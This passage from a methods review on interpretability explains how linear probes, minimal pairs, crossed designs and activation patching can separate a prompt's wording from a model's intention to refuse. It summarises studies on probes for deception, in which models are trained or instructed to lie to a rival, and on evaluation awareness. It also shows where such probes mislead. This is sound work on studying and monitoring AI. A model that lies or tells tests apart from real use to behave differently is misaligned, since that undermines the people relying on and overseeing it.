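where $c$ depends on the rest of the prompt. If word A makes the model refuse and word B makes it comply, the difference between the two states is

$$h_A - h_B = (u_A - u_B) + (v_{\text{refuse}} - v_{\text{comply}}) = \Delta u + \Delta v.$$

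Suppose a prompt tells the model to refuse any request containing "maple" and accept any request containing "cedar". Along the direction that a probe reads, the two words differ by 3, and the intentions to refuse and to accept differ by 1. The table splits each effect evenly around zero and shows what happens when the rule is reversed.

| Rule | Score with "maple" | Score with "cedar" | Difference |
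|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse "maple", accept "cedar" | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | −1.5 − 0.5 = −2 | 4 |
| Accept "maple", refuse "cedar" | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 | 2 |

A probe fitted under the original rule treats a positive score as a refusal. Under the reversed rule, the state encodes the intention just as strongly, but the difference shrinks from 4 to 2 and keeps its sign. The probe therefore still labels "maple" a refusal and "cedar" an acceptance, which is wrong every time.

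This is almost impossible to detect from the original data. If scores also vary randomly from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, the probe has an AUROC of 0.998 under the original rule and 0.08 under the reversed rule. With no intention effect, its AUROC under the original rule would still be 0.983. Testing on new requests doesn't help as long as they contain the same two words.

For a difference-in-means probe, the condition for failure is simple. The probe's direction is $\Delta u + \Delta v$, and after the reversal the difference between the states is $\Delta u - \Delta v$. The probe's score for that difference is

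$$(\Delta u + \Delta v)\cdot(\Delta u - \Delta v) = \lVert \Delta u \rVert^2 - \lVert \Delta v \rVert^2.$$

So the probe gets the reversed pairs wrong whenever the word part is longer than the intention part, whatever the angle between them.

Steering along this direction adds both parts at once. It could change the behaviour through the intention part even if the probe's accuracy came almost entirely from the word part. The probe and the steering can therefore succeed for different reasons.

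Real differences don't divide this cleanly, because a word's effect can depend on the prompt around it. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how the differences divide for refusals in Qwen3.5-4B. They added each of 24 harm-related words, such as "bomb", to each of 96 prompts, and compared each result with the same prompt plus a neutral word of equal length, such as "garden". In the differences at the last prompt token, 21% of the squared length was common to all prompts and words, 33% was specific to the prompt, 16% to the word, and 30% to the combination of the two.

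At the added word's own token, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to the word, and the difference barely tracked changes in the refusal rate. Near the end of the prompt, the difference along the common direction had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the change in refusal, measured on prompts and words not used to compute the direction. Moving the state along this direction by half the average difference changed refusal rates by about 8 percentage points, and nearly all of that change came from the last token.

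So a word's own trace can fade before the pre-response position while something related to refusal grows. The common part may not be an intention, because all 24 words were harm-related. It could partly encode the presence of such a word, which then makes refusal more likely.

### What a pair can hold fixed

Because a token's state cannot depend on later tokens, the two runs of a minimal pair have identical states before the first differing token. A probe has to give identical states the same score, so its AUROC at these positions is exactly 0.5 on complete pairs it was not trained on.

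Any other result points to a mistake. The prompts may differ earlier than the experimenter believes. If one of the two changed words has more tokens than the other, counting positions back from the end may match up different words. Or the experimenter may have split a pair between the training and test data. The probe can then score below 0.5, because it has learned the opposite label for the same state. Checking these positions takes little work and can expose errors that would also affect results at later positions.

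Sion used the same reasoning in a follow-up to the experiment on unchosen paths. The symbolic worlds in each pair differed in which of two locations the unchosen path ran through, but the model's choice and the states representing the two locations were bit-for-bit identical. A decoder that sees only this identical information must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. When Sion also gave the decoder the state before the answer, which could differ between the two worlds, accuracy was 52.1%, not clearly better than guessing.

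A decoder whose two guesses for a pair always differ will get both right half the time by luck, so 25%, the rate for two independent guesses, is too low a baseline for how often it gets both right. Sion noticed this in simulations and scored each world separately instead.

The ideal experiment would keep the entire prompt fixed and change only the intention. This is impossible at the pre-response position because the prompt fully determines the model's state there, even if repeated sampling yields both refusals and acceptances. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out that an experiment that holds the text fixed while forcing the behaviour must examine another position or intervene while the model writes.

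Every comparison at the end of the prompt is between different texts. A control can rule out one explanation, such as the identity of the changed word or the length of the prompt, but the texts always differ in some other way. For example, reversing the rule about "maple" and "cedar" changes the rule's wording, which may have its own effect.

Jayabahu ran into this problem when trying to separate the wording of an instruction to deceive from the deception itself. Prompts with matched wording made the model lie in about 56% to 59% of the relevant cases, compared with 80.5% for the original. Either the wording or the lower rate of lying could have caused the probe's different results on the two sets.

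### The trace of a single digit

A changed word can remain readable at the end of the prompt even when it has no bearing on the response. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, showed this with 77 school maths questions. Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in the last digit of one number, and for many questions made a second set of ten in which another number varied. The paper tested four models. Two are ordinary Qwen models, and the other two, both called Ouro, are looped, which means that they pass the text through the same layers up to four times.

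Merin gave one probe the model's unmodified states and another the states minus the average across the ten copies, which removes everything the copies share. Both probes predicted the digit from the state at the last prompt token, on kinds of question absent from their training data. The table gives their accuracy; random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The ranges cover different layers or loops, and the last two columns show the best result from a separate test with many more training questions.

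| Model | Average of the copies subtracted | Ordinary probe | Ordinary, 5,249 training questions | Ordinary, 45,249 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.72–0.92 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75–0.98 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58–0.99 | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The pair-based probe averaged between 0.79 and 0.88 in the three models other than Ouro-1.4B. The digit was clearly present, but an ordinary probe mostly failed to detect it.

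Merin then added an irrelevant sentence giving the number of benches in a nearby park. In Ouro-1.4B, the pair-based probe identified the last digit of that number with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00. When the sentence also gave the benches' colour, the probe identified the colour word with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. Changing the number of benches altered the first token of the answer in at most 2.6% of cases, so the probe was not detecting a changed answer.

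The traces are small. The spread among ten copies of a question was 3% to 7% of the spread between different questions, which explains why the ordinary probe failed. Subtracting within a minimal pair cancels the larger variation between questions, which is why the method is attractive, but it also makes the changed word very easy to detect.

Prompts built from a template can have the same effect without any subtraction. An ordinary probe read both numbers with at least 0.96 accuracy on bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", which differ only in their numbers.

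A probe that works on new prompts may still be detecting only a word copied from the prompt. Merin trained a probe on numbers needed for the answer, and it could also identify irrelevant numbers with an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.97. The model seems to encode a digit in much the same way wherever it appears, so a probe that detects only the digit can work on new prompts.

### Testing for more than a copy

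Merin developed a series of tests for whether a model has computed a value or merely copied the tokens that the value depends on. For example, a problem might contain the digits $a$ and $b$, with $a+b$ as the value of interest.

If the state contains only separate traces of the two digits, it has the form $f(a) + g(b)$. A linear probe on that state can identify the sum no better than the same probe given simple labels for the two digits. Merin measures the probe's accuracy on those labels, called the *copy ceiling*, and counts only accuracy above it. This excludes cases where the probe only uses copies of the digits. But exceeding the ceiling shows only that the model has combined the digits in some way.

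A state that mixes $a$ and $b$ in a general way may make $a+b$ and $a-b$ equally easy to read. Merin therefore swaps the operation, for example by changing a story in which someone receives stickers into one in which someone loses them. Let $D_+$ be how much more strongly the state encodes $a+b$ than $a-b$ in addition problems, and let $D_-$ be the reverse in subtraction problems. Merin averages the two:

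$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}.$$

A fixed preference for sums raises $D_+$ and lowers $D_-$ by the same amount, so it cancels. Like reversing the rule for "maple" and "cedar", the swap rules out signals that stay the same whatever the problem requires.

An early version of the swap compared probe accuracies and missed a value that the model was certainly about to write. At that position, probes could read even random functions of the two digits with an accuracy of 0.99 or more, so the correct value could not stand out. The later version first removes the copies and then compares how much of the remaining variance each value explains.

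Random mixing can still favour the correct operation by chance. To set a threshold, Merin built 420 sets of artificial states that contained copies and general mixtures of the digits but no separate code for the result. The highest score was 0.19 of the strength with which the state encoded the required value. Merin set the threshold at 0.30, and none of 420 new artificial sets passed it. In a later experiment with a separately calibrated threshold, one of 270 sets passed.

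In small models trained from scratch, the swap also succeeded at positions where the value was present but the answer did not depend on it. To test whether the model uses the value, Merin first takes the part of the state that encodes it and removes any overlap with the directions that encode the copied digits. Merin then replaces that part with the corresponding part from another problem. The value counts as used only if the output changes at least 10 percentage points more often than after an equally broad replacement along random directions.

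Removing the overlap made a large difference in two-step problems, where Qwen2.5-7B had to compute an intermediate value $b$ from two digits and then use it to find the answer. An ordinary probe identified $b$ with up to 0.64 accuracy before the model wrote any reasoning. Merin intervened in a short format where the model wrote $b$ and then the answer. Replacing the whole state at the end of the equation that defines $b$ made the model write the other problem's $b$ in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the directions for the copied digit did so also in 96%. Replacing the directions for $b$ did so in 30%, but in only 2% after Merin removed their overlap with the directions for the copied digit.

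Without this control, the 30% would have looked like evidence that the model computes $b$ in advance and then uses it. Most of that effect apparently came from the copied digit, which the model uses to compute $b$ later. Merin's result is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' earlier conclusion that models compute such values while writing their reasoning, but it doesn't settle the question because the operation swap was inconclusive at these positions.

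Removing the copy can also make the test miss information that the model uses. In one check on the small models, the removal left only 26% to 44% of the directions for a value the models were known to use, and the test then detected that use in only three of five models. In one of the other two, the same replacement without the removal had changed the answer in 97% of pairs. If a model encodes a word and an intention in overlapping directions, removing the word may remove much of the intention too.

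### A readable country with no effect

Merin also tested a fact that the model needs but never writes. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which requires connecting the city with its country and the country with its capital.

A simple classifier identified the country from the state at the last prompt token with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy from layer 12 upwards. Merin then replaced that entire state with the one from a prompt about a city in another country. Up to layer 20, this almost never changed the answer to the other country's capital, but at layer 24 it always did, presumably because the state held the capital by then.

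The model was using the country at a different position, the city's last token. Replacing the state there in layers 4 to 12 made the model produce the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. A narrower replacement, limited to the directions for the country and with the city's name removed, worked in 79% of 1,038 pairs at that token and in none at the last prompt token.

The lack of effect at the last token is informative because the same procedure changed most answers when Merin applied it to the city, which shows that the test can detect an effect. The case also shows that a fact can be almost perfectly readable at the pre-response position, and essential to the answer, while the model relies on the copy stored at an earlier token.

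These experiments cover arithmetic and factual recall, not refusals. In those tasks, a researcher can calculate the correct value and list the few tokens it depends on. A refusal may depend on many words and how they fit together, so it has no obvious copy ceiling. The pretrained models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. The results show that an irrelevant word can be readable at the end of a prompt, but they don't measure how much of any particular refusal probe's success comes from such words.

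### When two labels are the same

In the "maple" example, the labels "contains maple" and "leads to refusal" match on every prompt under the original rule, so no amount of data collected under that rule can show which one a probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing* and studied it in a simple game about truth and deception. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and asks it to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

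When the model talks to an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical. A probe trained only on these cases could be reading either. When it talks to a rival, the two labels are opposites. Every pair of prompts that the probe ranks correctly for one label is then ranked wrongly for the other, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1.$$

In one experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. But probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same states, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

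The second set of probes also had about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The true bit was still readable, but since the prompt stated it, the probe may have been reading the sort of copy that Merin found.

In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against a simple copy. However, in this version the model lied to rivals only some of the time.

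When two labels match on every training example, that alone doesn't determine which one a probe will follow. When Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes still tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Bürger and colleagues had earlier found a similar mixture in probes for true and false statements. A direction learned only from affirmative sentences combined truth with a component that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Adding negated sentences to the training data separated the two.

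The problem is especially relevant to experiments that compare an honest instruction with a deceptive one. The experimenter knows which instruction each prompt contains, and may use that as a label for whether the model lies. If a model lies at rate $d_{\text{honest}}$ under one instruction and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ under the other, the two labels agree at a rate of

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big],$$

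provided that both instructions appear equally often and that each answer is either true or false. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. Gemma 2 9B followed both instructions perfectly, and its labels always agreed.

Only cases in which the model disobeys can distinguish the instruction from the behaviour, so this kind of experiment cannot work on a model that always obeys. To collect 25 cases of disobedience, a researcher needs about 100 trials if the model obeys 75% of the time and about 2,500 if it obeys 99% of the time.

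Jayabahu also showed that a probe can succeed when the behaviour doesn't vary. Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't mention the bit, so none of them was a lie. Probes reading the model's states over these responses still distinguished the two instructions with AUROCs of at least 0.989. When the test data contained new games and new wordings of the instructions, the AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.95. An experimenter who had used the instruction as the label for lying would have reported that the probes detected lies.

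### Directions that change with the prompt

If a probe's direction partly encodes wording, it should change when the researcher rewords the same contrast. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this for evaluation awareness, a model's apparent recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers often measure evaluation awareness with a difference-in-means direction between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use.

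Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 contrasts. For example, human supervisors were watching the model in one description of a test, and the model was in a private chat in one description of ordinary use. The same task followed every description. The two sides of each contrast differ by much more than a single word, but as in a minimal pair, they differ in both content and wording.

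For a given contrast, the direction hardly depended on the tasks. Two directions computed from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different contrasts had an average similarity of only 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees). About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all contrasts, 40% depended on the description of the test, and 32% on the description of ordinary use.

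The average of 0.37 includes contrasts that share one of their two descriptions. If the directions have similar lengths, the similarity is only about 0.27 for contrasts with no description in common. The near-perfect agreement between halves of the tasks therefore shows that the researcher has measured the effect of one particular wording very precisely, but not whether the direction captures the intended concept.

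The choice of wording could even reverse a study's conclusion. Noël measured how the probe's performance changed with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. With the description of the test held fixed, the correlation between performance and the logarithm of size was 0.94 when the ordinary-use prompt described an agent midway through a job, −0.02 when it described a request from an app, and −0.82 when it described a private chat. Across all 36 contrasts, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. The results of two published studies with opposite conclusions both fell within this range.

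Four models are too few for a reliable correlation, but random variation between test items doesn't explain the results. When Noël split the items into two halves, the contrasts that showed an upward trend in one half tended to show it in the other. The trends had a reliability of 0.87 after correction for the smaller samples. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores, averaged over all the contrasts.

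More test items would not solve this problem. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, comparing the models with a single contrast scored 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this score to only 0.021, while unlimited contrasts would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine contrasts if the models differ as much as published results suggest.

A direction can also score well on the test sets just by responding to differences in vocabulary or format. A classifier using only word counts separated the two classes in the evaluation-awareness set with an AUROC of 0.993. It did equally well on a set of harmful and harmless requests that researchers use to study refusal. In Noël's reanalysis of published results for four models, directions built with randomly flipped labels, which have no consistent meaning, typically reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

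Averaging over many wordings reduces what is specific to each one but can't remove what they all share. All of Noël's descriptions of a test refer to some kind of scrutiny, such as supervision, grading or certification. Even the 27% that their directions have in common may therefore reflect those topics rather than a belief that a test is under way.

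## Experiments that separate wording from intention

A researcher can check whether a probe depends on particular words by testing it on wordings it has never seen.

### Matched endings and unseen wordings

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) combined this check with identical prompt endings. In each message, a user shares something they made and ends with a line such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the opening sentences show whether the user wants recognition or criticism. Kwon wrote eight openings for each wish and spread them over 60 objects, for a total of 120 messages. Kwon then trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's state at the pre-response position, using seven pairs of openings and testing on the eighth, and repeated this until every pair had served as the test.

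The probe's accuracy was 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. A classifier using only word counts scored 0.48, about the same as guessing. Kwon also ran a deliberately flawed version that used words typical of each wish and had no unseen openings. There the probe scored 1.00 at every layer, including layer 6, so much of the early-layer accuracy in that version came from particular words.

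The identical ending guarantees that the last tokens don't differ, but attention can still carry information about earlier words into them, as Merin's digits showed. The unseen openings are a stronger control. They rule out a probe that relies on particular words, but not one that relies on something all the openings of one kind have in common. For example, the openings that invited criticism contained a request and the others did not. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which both kinds contained a request, and the probe still reached 0.90 to 1.00 in four models, compared with 0.69 for word counts. Sixteen openings are a small sample of the ways to express a wish, but the probe also classified 23 freely written messages correctly.

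The probe here detects the user's intention rather than the model's. Qwen2.5-3B gave unwanted feedback in 35% of its replies to users who wanted recognition. Even a perfect reading of what the user wanted would correctly predict whether this model gives feedback only a little over 70% of the time. Experiments with matched endings and varied wording therefore still need labels that come from the model's behaviour.

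Kwon also steered the model towards recognition at layer 30 while it wrote, which raised the share of replies without unwanted feedback from 65% to 98%. But in the two Qwen models that Kwon tested this way, the steering also suppressed feedback that users had asked for, which fell from 77% to 7% in one model and from 80% to 12% in the other.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter split, with two vocabularies that shared no words. The same pattern might appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. They trained a probe to detect the pattern on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, and trained a separate probe to identify the words. In the middle layers, the pattern became easier to detect and the words harder to identify. However, both probes used only what each layer added to the state,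 so the state could still have contained the words from earlier layers.

### Crossing the word with the behaviour

Unseen words show that a signal is general, but a general signal may still be about the topic. Reversing the rule in the prompt deals with this by pairing every word with both behaviours. In the earlier example, the reversal reduced the difference between the scores for "maple" and "cedar" from 4 to 2, because the intention effect $\Delta v$ changes sign and the word effect $\Delta u$ does not:

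$$D_{\text{original}} = \Delta u + \Delta v = 4, \qquad D_{\text{reversed}} = \Delta u - \Delta v = 2.$$

Half the sum of the two differences is the word effect, and half their difference is the intention effect:

$$\Delta u = \frac{4+2}{2} = 3, \qquad \Delta v = \frac{4-2}{2} = 1.$$

The same calculation works for whole states, where it gives one direction for the word and another for the intention. The wording of the rule also affects the state, but this effect cancels because each difference compares two prompts with the same rule. Random variation remains, and if each score has a standard deviation of 1, so does the estimate of $\Delta v$ from one set of four prompts. Averaging over 25 sets reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, which is small enough to detect an effect of 1.

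A crossed design also prevents a probe from succeeding by adding separate signals for the word and the rule. Suppose the probe gives a prompt with word $w$ and rule $r$ the score $f(w) + g(r)$. Each of the two refused prompts can be compared with each of the two accepted ones. For every comparison in which the refused prompt scores higher, there is another in which the accepted prompt scores higher by the same amount. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, however clearly the state encodes the word and the rule. A higher AUROC requires a signal that depends on the combination of word and rule.

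How the researcher reverses the rule matters. Suppose the original is "refuse maple, accept cedar". Swapping the nouns gives "refuse cedar, accept maple". The word that leads to refusal comes first in both versions, so a probe could succeed by detecting that word's position in the rule. Swapping the verbs ("accept maple, refuse cedar") avoids this, since "maple" stays first whether it leads to refusal or acceptance.

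The estimate of $\Delta v$ includes everything that depends on the combination of word and rule. A model that has worked out that the rule requires a refusal would produce such a signal even if it then ignored the rule. Separating the instruction from the decision requires prompts on which the model sometimes disobeys, as Jayabahu's experiments on deception showed. A refusal that follows an arbitrary rule about trees may also work differently from a refusal to help with identity theft. Natural refusals are much harder to cross with wording, because no simple rule would make a model refuse a cake recipe for the reasons it normally refuses to explain identity theft, or explain identity theft for the reasons it normally provides the recipe.

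### Paired worlds with some inputs held fixed

When researchers can't vary the behaviour independently of the word, they may still be able to hold part of the model's internal information fixed. Sion came to this design after two failures in experiments on unchosen paths. Each prompt gave Gemma 4 31B rules describing two branching paths, and the model answered with the letter of the better one.

Sion's first target was the last location on the unchosen path. In all 300 pilot worlds, this was the location with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so Sion replaced it with a location in the middle of the path. The preregistered test counted a pair of worlds as correct only if the probe was right in both, which random guessing among six candidates would achieve 2.8% of the time. The probe scored 2.0%, no better than guessing, and failed to beat three of its four baselines, including the one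 based on the text and the model's choice.

The failure was weak evidence about the model, because the same kind of probe also couldn't identify locations that the prompt named. The probe represented each candidate by vectors from before the first layer. When Sion instead used the model's states at the candidates' names, the score on pairs rose to about 69%. But this result was flawed too, because only two locations were possible at that depth, one on each path, so knowing the chosen one was enough to identify the other by elimination. A decoder that did this scored 82%.

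For the third attempt, Sion built the paired worlds described earlier, which differ in how the unchosen path continues. In the prompt, the rules that differed came after the names of the two possible locations, so the states at those names were identical. Sion verified this in 1,000 pairs.

The limit of 50% for a decoder that sees only this fixed information, $z$, also holds if the decoder guesses partly at random. Let B and C be the right answers in the two worlds. If the decoder guesses B with probability $q$, it guesses C with probability at most $1-q$, so its average accuracy is

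$$\frac{P(\text{guess B} \mid z) + P(\text{guess C} \mid z)}{2} \le \frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

If a probe is also given the model's state before the answer and scores above 0.5, it must be using information from that state. The proof rules out elimination and any other method based on the fixed inputs. It doesn't show that the model imagined the unchosen path, since the state could also reflect the changed rules or a calculation that works backwards from the rewards.

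A short formula shows why 25% was the wrong chance level for being right in both worlds. Let $X$ and $X'$ be 1 when the guesses in the two worlds are correct and 0 otherwise. If each is right half the time by luck,

$$P(\text{both correct}) = \frac{1}{4} + \mathrm{Cov}(X, X'),$$

which is 1/4 if the two guesses are independent, but can be anything from 0 to 1/2 otherwise. When Sion simulated opposite guesses with no information behind them, the 25% rule declared a success every time. The replacement test, which scored each world separately and allowed for related worlds, gave false positives in 2.2% to 2.5% of such simulations, as intended.

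The first run of the new design scored 47.9%, but this result couldn't be interpreted because the probe failed its positive control. It identified a location on the *chosen* path among twelve candidates only 39.9% of the time, and Sion had required 80%. With more training data and a different layer, the probe reached 88.6% on the control and identified the continuation of the chosen path with 75.6% accuracy. These improved results made the 52.1% for the unchosen path (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%) informative.

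This null result applies only to a simple probe at one layer and one position in a single model, and it does not prove that the information is absent. The interval is consistent with a small effect, and Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 groups of worlds would have only a 35% chance of detecting a two-point advantage. A different decoder might also recover the information.

### Checks for any probe

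Every probe needs a text baseline that is given the full prompt, including any rule, and is capable of using it. In a crossed design, a classifier that adds up evidence from separate words will score an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, so beating it proves little. A program that looks up the word in the rule would perfectly predict the responses of a model that follows the rule. Kwon's word-count baseline has a similar weakness, because another language model could easily infer what the user wanted from the same messages.

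Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe shows how well it can do by luck. Kwon's probe reached up to 0.61 with shuffled labels, so an accuracy of 0.60 on the real ones would have been no better than luck. This check can reveal overfitting and some mistakes in the evaluation, but not whether the probe detects the wrong property, because shuffling breaks the probe's link to both the word and the behaviour.

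*Control tasks* test how easily a probe can memorise a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

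| Probe | Real labels | Random label per word | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have done nearly as well by recognising each word and looking up its label. Low selectivity doesn't prove that it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method scored 74.5% on them, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

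In experiments on intention, the researcher has to choose control labels that test for the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two controls to test whether its probes were recognising where in the reasoning a state came from. One gave all states at the same position a single random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the second control's by 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

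With minimal pairs, a probe may only be detecting the changed word. A control task can't test for this if the only words are "maple" and "cedar", because any labels that distinguish them are either the real labels or their exact opposite, and both are equally easy to learn. With 40 words, the researcher can assign labels at random and measure how well the probe memorises them, then test the probe trained on the real labels with words absent from its training.

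How the researcher splits the data can matter even more. Both prompts in a pair, and every other prompt that uses the same changed words, must go into the same part of the split. In *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), a probe identified the role of a word in a sentence with 98.9% accuracy when it had trained on the same pair of words, such as "doctor" and "nurse". When the researchers kept whole word pairs out of the training data, probes at the end of the sentence scored only 28% to 32%, below chance, a failure that a random split would have hidden. Two of the same kinds of probe did transfer to new pairs when applied at the word itself.

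Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) combined several of these checks in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They had five models judge how responsible characters in short stories were, and trained probes to identify properties such as whether a character had acted intentionally. For one set of stories, they held out each of eight scenario types from training in turn. The probes outperformed versions trained on shuffled labels in all five models. In Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models, they also outperformed a word-based text baseline at most layers.

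Yu and colleagues then steered the models with each probe's direction, and compared the results with steering along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label comparison is useful because its direction comes from the same fitting procedure and lacks only the relation to the real labels. The directions for intention and obligation passed both comparisons in all five models at 60% and 80% of the models' depth. But the researchers measured only the one-word judgement that came next.

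### Removing what the probe reads

Steering adds a signal, so it can't show that the model needs the information a probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues instead removed information from BERT, an older model that predicts a word from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Without any deletion, BERT was right about 94% of the time in this test.

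| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's word predictions clearly depended on information about parts of speech. Information about where phrases start was easy to decode, but removing this information did not make the predictions worse. The result for syntactic relations is less informative, because removing them meant deleting 738 of the state's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage.

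Removing a property can also remove related information. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct property again and retrained the last step of the prediction. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech, to 97.3%, but reached only 73.8% for syntactic relations, so removing those relations had destroyed more information than intended.

Many studies delete only the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this isn't enough. If a state holds the same value twice, as $h = (y, y)$, a probe may read only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read the value from the second. If the model uses the second copy, the deletion won't change its behaviour, even if it needs the value.

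Jiang tested this on small models that tracked simple quantities, such as how many brackets were open. After one direction was deleted, a new probe did as well as the original in nearly every case, even where the deletion had reduced the model's accuracy on the task by close to a third. The full procedure gave clearer results, removing 71% and 89% of the task accuracy in two pretrained models, while deleting equally many random directions removed less than 3%. Fitting one more probe after a deletion is an easy way to check whether the information is gone.

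Even the full procedure removes only the information that a linear probe can read. When applied at the pre-response position, it also leaves every earlier token unchanged, so the model can recompute the refusal from those tokens. If the removal had no effect, that would not show that the model doesn't use the information at all.

### Two more donors for a patch

Patching experiments usually change the wording and the behaviour at once. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used pairs of requests in which changing the verb led the model to call a tool. Replacing the state at the last prompt position in layer 24 restored the tool call in every held-out prompt. But the inserted state came from a prompt with a different verb, so it may have carried information about the verb, the decision or both. The test also measured only the most likely first token.

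Two more donors can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the recipient asks about cedar under the original rule, which the model accepts. The table shows what should happen after a patch, depending on what the donor's state passes on.

| Donor | What the model did on the donor prompt | If the state passes on the decision | If it passes on the word | If it passes on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
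| "Maple", original rule | refused | refuse | refuse | accept |
| "Cedar", reversed rule | refused | refuse | accept | refuse |
| "Maple", reversed rule | accepted | accept | refuse | refuse |

In the last row, if the state passes on only the word "maple", a donor that the model accepted would cause a refusal, because the recipient's rule requires the model to refuse that word. An experiment with the first donor, the usual choice, can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the decision.

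A state that holds separate copies of the word and the rule would produce the same pattern as a decision, because the model could combine the two copies afterwards. To rule this out, the researcher can take the intention direction from the crossed design, remove its overlap with the word and rule directions, and replace only the component of the state along the direction that remains. Merin's results show that removing the overlap can also make the test miss a real effect.

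Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used similar donors on a simpler task. A model sees examples of three-word patterns and has to complete a new one. Under one rule the third word repeats the first, and under the other it repeats the second. Wessel gave Gemma 2 2B two words without any examples and inserted, at the last token, the outputs of 16 attention heads from donor prompts with ten examples that ended in the same two words. Donors for the first rule raised the share of completions that followed it from 1% to 56%, and donors for the second rule raised the share that followed that one from 8% to 73%. The words to be completed were the same throughout, so they can't explain why the two donors had opposite effects.

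Wessel also tried donors with the same rule but entirely different words, and inserted only the heads that seemed to carry the rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked almost as well as using donors with the same words (36% compared with 39% for one rule, and 37% compared with 38% for the other). Donors with different words had 73% of the effect of same-word donors on the first rule in Gemma, and 49% on the second rule in Qwen 3 4B. Those two models seem to mix the rule with something specific to the words. Because the answer is a single word, the experiment doesn't show whether such a signal would last through a longer response.

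Researchers can also vary the prompt that receives the patch. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), the donor prompt states a constraint on the answer. One recipient is a prompt where the constraint applies, and the other is a version without it. To pass a test fixed in advance, the patch must shift the log-odds between the right answer and a tempting wrong one by more than 1 in the first recipient and by no more than 1 in the second. A state that merely favours one answer should shift the log-odds in both and fail. The test may be too strict, because a state that carries the constraint might also affect the prompt that lacks it.

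### A complete design for one claim

The following hypothetical experiment would test the claim that a model has decided to refuse by the end of the prompt.

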